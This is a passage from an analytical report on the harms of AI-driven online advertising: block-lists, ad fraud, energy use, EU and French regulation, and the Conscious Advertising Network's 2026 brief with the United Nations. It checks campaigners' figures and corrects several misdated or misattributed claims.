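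The summary also said that AI wasn't yet good enough to police hateful content efficiently. According to the United Nations brief, the AI tools that advertisers use to avoid unsuitable pages still miss nuance and sarcasm.

### Block-lists

Advertisers have tried to protect themselves with block-lists, the simplest of which are lists of words. When an ad slot comes up for auction, software checks the page for those words and withholds the advertiser's bid if it finds one. With fewer bidders, the slot sells for less or doesn't sell.

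The software matches words without considering their context. An advertiser might include "lesbian" on a block-list to avoid pornography, but the list also blocks an article about a lesbian wedding. Kingaby cites a Vice investigation which found that such lists included "lesbian" or "Muslim" more often than "murder". She also says that block-lists prevent publishers from earning money from 73 per cent of safe LGBTQ+ content, and that some minority publications have closed or had to look for other funding.

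She credits the 73 per cent to Jerry Daykin of Outvertising, an LGBTQ+ advertising group, and Christopher Kenna. Her article doesn't say which lists or publications they looked at, or who judged the content safe, so the figure is best treated as a campaigner's estimate of a real problem. A page could also fail one advertiser's check and still carry another's ads if the two block different words.

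News is affected in the same way, because serious news often contains words like "attack" and "death". The UN brief says that advertisers' efforts to avoid unsuitable content often restrict ads on climate coverage and on content serving marginalised groups. A word list doesn't separate accurate climate articles from false ones, so it may defund both. It can also miss disinformation, since a fake story about vaccines may contain none of the listed words.

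An advertiser could instead buy ads only on a list of sites it trusts. This avoids most of these mistakes, but it takes more work and may leave out small publishers that nobody has reviewed.

### Ad fraud

Fraudsters can collect ad revenue without attracting any readers. In a typical scheme, someone sets up a website, offers its ad slots for sale, and programs bots to load the pages. Each visit starts an auction, and the winning advertiser pays to show an ad to a bot. Other fraudsters trick people into clicking or pay them to do it.

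Kingaby writes that between a third and a half of internet traffic is fake, much of it linked to ad fraud. Calling it fake is misleading if the figure includes all automated traffic, because search engines also use bots to index the web. She also quotes Adobe's estimate that 28 per cent of web traffic might not be human, and the research group Botlab's estimate that 23 per cent of traffic is fraudulent. The United Nations brief gives more recent industry figures, with 16 to 17 per cent of programmatic transactions flagged as fraudulent and invalid traffic making up about 8.5 per cent of ad views. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that fraud has fallen since 2020.

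### Energy and carbon

Every auction, fraudulent or not, uses electricity in data centres, networks and the viewer's device. *Environmental impact assessment of online advertising*, published in September 2018, estimates that online advertising used between 20.38 and 282.75 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2016. The Mozilla Foundation gives the same range but wrongly dates it to 2019, and Kingaby later wrongly dated the paper's central carbon estimate to 2017.

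The paper, Pärssinen, Kotila and colleagues (2018), in *Environmental impact assessment of online advertising*, gives these estimates for 2016:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 20.38 | 106 | 282.75 |
| Emissions (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | 11.53 | 60 | 159.93 |
| Part of those emissions from fraudulent traffic | 2.65 | 13.87 | 36.78 |

The researchers estimated that the internet's devices, networks and data centres used 1,059 TWh of electricity. They worked out that advertising made up about a tenth of internet traffic and assigned it the same share of the electricity. To get emissions, they multiplied advertising's share by 0.5656 kg per kilowatt-hour, a figure for the German grid. For fraud, they took 23 per cent of the result, using an estimate from Botlab, where two of them worked.

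The highest estimate of online advertising's energy use is 14 times the lowest. The paper's range for the internet as a whole is much narrower, from 791 to 1,334 TWh, so most of the spread must come from uncertainty about advertising's share. In earlier studies, figures for the electricity needed to move a gigabyte over the internet differed by a factor of more than 21,000, partly because researchers disagreed about which equipment to include. A router or a phone screen uses much of its electricity whether or not it is handling an ad, so the central estimate doesn't show how much energy the world would save without ads. A fake view may also use less energy than a real one, because a bot in a data centre doesn't light up a phone.

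Ads clearly add to the load, though. Pärssinen and colleagues cite a 2015 test in which the Boston.com page needed 4 megabytes for its articles and another 15.4 megabytes for ads and trackers.

Euronews (2022) reported a much higher figure, 1 per cent of all the energy used on Earth, for serving online ads. The world uses well over 100,000 TWh a year, so 1 per cent would be more than 1,000 TWh, over three times the top of the 2016 range. Someone may have confused energy with electricity, since 1 per cent of the world's electricity would be close to the top of that range.

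Kingaby also wrote that training one AI model produces 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide. She was almost certainly rounding a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They calculated about 284,000 kg for an automated search that tried many designs for a language model, so the figure was never typical of training one model. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google, where the search had taken place, put its actual emissions at about 3,200 kg, nearly 90 times less. Some later models have used far more energy than the search did, but Kingaby's figure doesn't measure emissions from the models that choose ads.

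Mozilla also wrote in its summary that data centres' energy use "continues to double every four years". At that rate, it would have quadrupled between 2010 and 2018. In early 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues had estimated in the journal *Science* that it rose by only about 6 per cent over that period, because equipment became much more efficient.

Data centres' electricity use has since grown much faster. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that their use had grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017. It projected that they would use about 945 TWh by 2030, a rate of growth that doubles consumption roughly every five years. The claim may therefore prove nearly right for the decade after Kingaby's report, although it was wrong for the decade before.

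It is unclear how much of this is due to advertising. The 2016 estimate is still quoted, for example in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, but it predates the recent growth in data centres and the use of generative AI to make ads. *CarbonTag* (González-Cabañas, Callejo and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to approximate the energy use of online ads from inside the browser. An advertiser could use a tool like this to find and replace the ads that use the most energy, without knowing the global total.

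## What Kingaby asked of regulators and industry, and what followed

Kingaby thought advertisers were treating these harms one at a time, after the damage was done. Her main proposal in 2020 was mediated forums where advertisers and people outside the industry would work on the problems together. The Mozilla Foundation lists digital rights groups, consumer protection experts, funders, publishers and advertisers as members of the forums. Members would look for harms as new technology spread, start projects to reduce them, and watch for unforeseen problems.

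This list omits platforms, which is odd because their software determines who sees many of the ads. By 2021 Kingaby had added technology providers and environmental groups. She also wanted groups directly affected by discrimination to take part, so that human rights would have "equal weight to corporate interest".

The forums would have four priorities:

- Consumer protection and human rights would guide the design of new AI tools. A company might check whether a tool shows job ads equally to men and women before using it.
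- AI stewardship meant using AI sparingly and acting on harms as they emerged.
- Supply-chain accountability meant that advertisers would answer for the websites and adtech firms they pay, as they do for the factories that make their products.
- Funding a healthy internet meant spending ad budgets on diverse voices, good content and accountable platforms.

Equal standing would be hard to achieve. The companies hold the data on who saw which ad, and they can leave a forum they dislike. Kingaby did not say in her articles who would pay the mediator or what would happen if an advertiser ignored the forum's advice. She offered the Conscious Advertising Network (CAN), which she co-chaired, as proof that the idea worked. In her article for the trade, she wrote that such forums had produced "brilliant results" on hate speech, misinformation and fraud, but she gave no examples.

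### Proposals to lawmakers

Kingaby and Frederike Kaltheuner addressed their policy brief, "Ad Break for Europe", to a European Commission that had just set out its plans for data, AI and platforms. In the introduction, they warned that several separate laws would each touch on advertising but might all fail to deal with its core harms. They wanted the EU to invest early in other ways to fund the web, arguing that Europe would otherwise end up with "a tamed version of surveillance capitalism".

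Kingaby's 2021 article was more specific. She asked governments to:

- make every advertiser publish its site list, the record of web domains on which its ads have appeared;
- define disinformation in law, and stop content that meets the definition from earning ad money or getting a boost from recommendation software;
- restrict advertising by high-carbon industries, as many countries do for tobacco and alcohol.

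The warning about piecemeal law has held up well. In 2025, *The future of ads regulation in the EU*, by the law firm Clifford Chance, still described a fragmented system spread across consumer, privacy and competition law. By then the Commission had withdrawn its proposed ePrivacy Regulation, one of the reforms Kingaby and Kaltheuner had discussed, because the proposal lacked support.

### Site lists and France's Avia law

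If a company published a list of the sites where its ads ran, a journalist could check it for known hate or disinformation sites. The company would also have to look at the list, which matters because most executives in the *Nature* study of misinformation funding didn't know where their ads ran.

Kingaby wrote, incorrectly, that France's Avia law already required companies to publish their site lists every month. The law was mainly about making platforms remove hateful content quickly. The version that parliament passed on 13 May 2020, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à lutter contre les contenus haineux sur internet* (2020), had a much narrower rule on advertising. A public authority would keep a list of sites it had asked internet providers to block for copying a site that a court had already ordered blocked. Any advertiser doing business with a listed site would have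 to disclose this at least once a year. A company with ads on 50,000 domains, two of them on the list, would have had to name only those two.

Even this rule never took effect. On 18 June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down the law's central penalties. According to Ministère de la Justice's *Proposition de loi visant à lutter contre les contenus haineux sur internet* (2020), these applied to platforms that failed to remove terrorist or child abuse material within an hour, or clearly illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In the final text, published in the Journal officiel as *LOI no 2020-766 du 24 juin 2020* (2020), a note of unconstitutionality replaces both advertising articles. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that provisions linked to the removal duty were struck down with it, so the Council doesn't seem to have objected to advertising disclosure as such. Kingaby relied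 on a 2020 article by two campaigners and apparently missed the ruling.

In *Amendement no CL42*, French politicians Bothorel, Abadie and colleagues (2019) had also proposed a tougher measure, with up to a year in prison and a €250,000 fine for advertisers who failed to keep their ads off hateful pages. They argued that this was technically feasible because adtech firms already track where ads appear in order to reach more people, but they withdrew the amendment.

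No EU law requires public site lists. The closest rule is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes very large platforms keep public libraries of the ads they show, including who paid and how the ads were targeted. These libraries cover ads on the platform and don't show which posts the ads appeared beside. The 2026 United Nations brief, which CAN co-wrote, calls them inadequate for rigorous research.

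The brief calls instead for "object-level transparency", a record of the exact post, feed, creator or AI answer that each ad accompanied. This is roughly a site list for platforms, where an entry reading "youtube.com" would be almost useless to a researcher. Such detailed records could also expose information about viewers, so the brief calls for limits on the data they contain.

### Disinformation and high-carbon advertising

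The EU has not given disinformation the kind of legal definition Kingaby wanted. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society, and a code of conduct on disinformation has been part of that system since July 2025. The code includes commitments to cut off advertising income from disinformation, but companies choose whether to sign it.

A binding definition would be easier to enforce but much harder to defend. Kingaby wanted the definition to cover messages that deny climate change or delay action on it. Denial often involves false claims, but "delay" can also mean arguing that other countries should act first or that a policy costs too much. A government could use such a definition to cut a newspaper's income for opposing a carbon tax. The dispute over the Global Disinformation Index shows how contentious these judgements are even when a private body makes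 them.

Her proposal on high-carbon advertising has had more success, though in individual countries and cities. France banned most fossil fuel advertising in 2022, and The Hague banned ads for fossil fuels, flights and cruises from 2025. The EU has no general ban. More than 20 governments initially signed the Belém Declaration, which was launched at the COP30 climate talks in 2025. It calls on companies to advertise in ways that are transparent and respect human rights. According to the UN brief, a charter to put this into practice for climate advertising is still in development.

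### Profiling and manipulation

Some EU lawmakers wanted to go further than Kingaby's published proposals. During the negotiations on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a left-to-centre coalition sought a total ban on targeted ads, as Bertuzzi recounts in *EU policymakers have adtech in sight for future regulation*. The coalition got a partial ban. Since February 2024, the DSA has barred all but the smallest online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions. It also bars them from showing profiled ads to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

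This ban is the closest match between EU law and the harms in Kingaby's report, but it leaves large gaps. It covers platforms that host other people's content, so it doesn't apply to a news site selling an ordinary ad slot through an exchange. Gender isn't on the list of sensitive data, so a platform that shows a job ad mostly to men doesn't break the ban, although it may break discrimination law.

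The AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, seems even closer to Kingaby's concerns because it prohibits manipulative AI systems, though only those that meet a demanding test. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed choice. Those techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that do similar harm by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

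A platform might show gambling ads to a compulsive gambler because its model predicts a click. The harm may well be significant, but the platform has used no obviously deceptive technique, and it is unclear whether a gambling problem counts as one of the vulnerabilities listed in the Act. The Act's preamble adds that common, lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. The ban will probably not cover most delivery optimisation. A television that chose ads by reading viewers' faces would probably be allowed too, because the Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, but its operator would have to tell viewers and comply with data protection law.

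Two other measures could come closer to what she wanted, but neither is law yet. Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would let people set their privacy choices once in the browser and require websites to obey them. Check My Ads, which campaigns for adtech reform, thinks this could end consent banners, though it says most of the original package weakened privacy law. The Commission's draft exempts media companies because they depend on advertising, so news sites could keep their banners.

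The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation. Mozilla's *Digital Fairness Act Consultation submission* (2025) argues that existing law leaves gaps in personalisation and online advertising. It asks for a centrally enforced regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. *Perspectives for the Regulation of Personalised Advertising* (2025), from the German consumer federation vzbv, reviews six existing EU laws and proposes a ban on tracking and profiling for advertising.

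The similarities are better explained by many people working on the same problems at once, and are not evidence that Kingaby's report changed the law. The Commission had been consulting on the DSA since the summer of 2020 and published its draft that December, less than three months after the report.

### Can the web pay its way without profiling?

Defenders of personalised ads say the ads fund free services. Implement Consulting Group's *Personalised advertising in the EU* estimates that in 2023 personalised ads generated €100 billion in revenue, added €25 billion to the EU's GDP and supported 570,000 jobs. The GDP figure is about 0.15 per cent of the EU economy. A ban would cost the economy less than the total value of personalised ads, because advertisers would spend some of the money on other ads.

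The main alternative is contextual advertising, which chooses ads based on the content of the page rather than data about the reader. A shoe company might advertise beside a marathon report, whoever is reading it. The Norwegian Consumer Council argued in *Time to ban surveillance-based advertising* (2021) that contextual ads could still fund content.

Estimates of what publishers would lose vary widely. In 2019 Google switched off tracking cookies for a random share of readers, and the 500 largest publishers in its test earned 52 per cent less on average from those readers. The same year, Veronica Marotta and two colleagues studied millions of ad sales at a large American media company and found that a cookie raised the company's revenue by about 4 per cent.

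Google's experiment probably overstates the cost of a ban. If only 10 readers in 100 lose their cookies, advertisers can spend their budgets on the other 90, and the price of reaching the 10 collapses. Under a ban, all 100 would lose them, and advertisers would have no tracked readers to switch to on those sites. Some of the money would still go to large platforms, which have a lot of data on their logged-in users, unless the ban covered them too. The 4 per cent figure probably understates the cost, because it comes from one company and from a market where tracking was normal. The cost would probably differ a lot between publishers.

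Contextual advertising would solve only some of the problems Kingaby listed. It helps a respected newspaper sell advertising, because advertisers can no longer follow its readers to cheaper sites. But it might still place a vitamin ad beside a false story about vaccines. In a chatbot, the context is whatever the user has just typed, so an ad can still be based on something very personal.

Public funding for the web's alternatives, the other half of "Ad Break for Europe", is still being proposed. In March 2026, the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Ads for News, News for Ads* again set out how governments could reform the ad market as news revenue shrank.

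### CAN after 2020

CAN grew from 66 members in August 2019 to over 180 and added a seventh manifesto, according to BIMA's *The Conscious Advertising Network (CAN)*. By April 2026 it had over 200 members. This growth shows that companies were willing to join, but gives little indication of whether they changed where they advertise.

In 2025 CAN published its guiding principles, which members follow in four steps. A member first trains its staff and builds the principles into its work, then applies them to its ads (through casting and sustainable production, for example) and to where it buys space. The last steps are six guides on particular subjects and a set of "Conscious Questions". Creativebrief reports that Kingaby wanted a "culture of asking questions" across the industry. About AI, an advertiser might ask a supplier why its software bought a certain slot and whether anyone outside the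 company had audited it.

Questions are easy to ask and may expose a supplier that has no answer, but suppliers don't have to reply. According to the UN brief, voluntary standards in general suffer from inconsistent uptake and limited accountability. CAN has since started to seek binding rules as well. In 2026 it launched a policy platform at an online event called *Transparency and Accountability in the age of the rage machine*.

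### When a shared standard looks like a boycott

Voluntary cooperation also carries a legal risk that Kingaby's articles on the report don't discuss. A company can generally refuse to advertise on a site for any reason, but competitors that agree to refuse together may break competition law.

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) ran into this problem. The WFA, the advertisers' federation that hosted Kingaby's webinar in 2020, had founded GARM in 2019. GARM published common definitions of content that ads shouldn't support, such as terrorism and hate speech. In August 2024 X, formerly Twitter, sued the WFA and several advertisers, alleging that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott. The WFA closed GARM two days later, before any court had ruled on the case, and said the allegations had drained its resources.

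US Federal Trade Commission orders have since restricted advertising agencies' use of lists of blocked publishers. The Media Leader's *UN and CAN warn of AI-driven global information integrity crisis* reports that Publicis, WPP and Dentsu settled in the same month that the UN brief appeared. An advertiser can still write its own list, but a small company may not have the staff to do it.

Kingaby's site lists would probably survive this kind of challenge better than a shared standard, because each company would publish facts about its own ads and then decide alone what to do. A forum is more exposed because advertisers could use its meetings to agree on which sites to drop, which would invite the same accusation GARM faced. Its members could still safely discuss how to measure harm.

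### The 2026 brief with the United Nations

The UN brief is the most prominent product of CAN's work with civil society and international bodies. It names five risks:

- AI companies need income, so advertisers may end up paying for chatbots with addictive or manipulative features.
- AI tools that are supposed to keep ads away from harmful content often fail, and a platform's own tools may put its revenue first.
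- Advertising and public information increasingly depend on fragile AI infrastructure that a few large technology companies control. About 45 per cent of the world's data centres are in the United States.
- AI summaries take readers and income away from independent media.
- When AI agents buy ads from other automated systems, it becomes very hard to trace who funded what.

In *A Trillion Dollars in Leverage*, the campaign coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation words the risks differently, listing weak regulation instead of fragile infrastructure.

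The brief advises advertisers to demand records of each placement, independent audits of ad exchanges, and an explanation of what AI agents buy. It also advises them to avoid sites made only to carry ads and to set up multi-year funds for journalism, separate from their normal ad spending. It recommends that policymakers make placement records compulsory, require independent assessments of large adtech systems, and create public registers of the AI models used in advertising.

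Much of this develops Kingaby's priorities from 2020, especially supply-chain accountability and funding a healthy internet. But the brief's endnotes don't cite her report, so the clearest link between the two is Kingaby herself. One of her earlier ideas has become less prominent. In 2020 she wanted the industry to use AI sparingly, but in UN News' *AI in advertising risks fuelling information crisis, UN warns* (2026) she says the work is "not about slowing innovation".

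The brief appeals to advertisers' self-interest, partly with evidence from organisations that have a stake in the findings. It cites Ebiquity, a consultancy that sells media audits, for the claim that transparency can improve returns by double-digit percentages. To show that television ads bring the best returns, it uses a study published by Thinkbox, the marketing body for British commercial television. Both findings may be right, but they deserve the same caution as the industry's figures on personalised ads.

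It may also overestimate advertisers' power over the largest platforms. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies paused their ads on Facebook over hate speech, yet Facebook's revenue that quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, because millions of smaller advertisers kept buying. Advertisers may have more influence over AI companies that have just begun to sell ads and still need big brands to try them.
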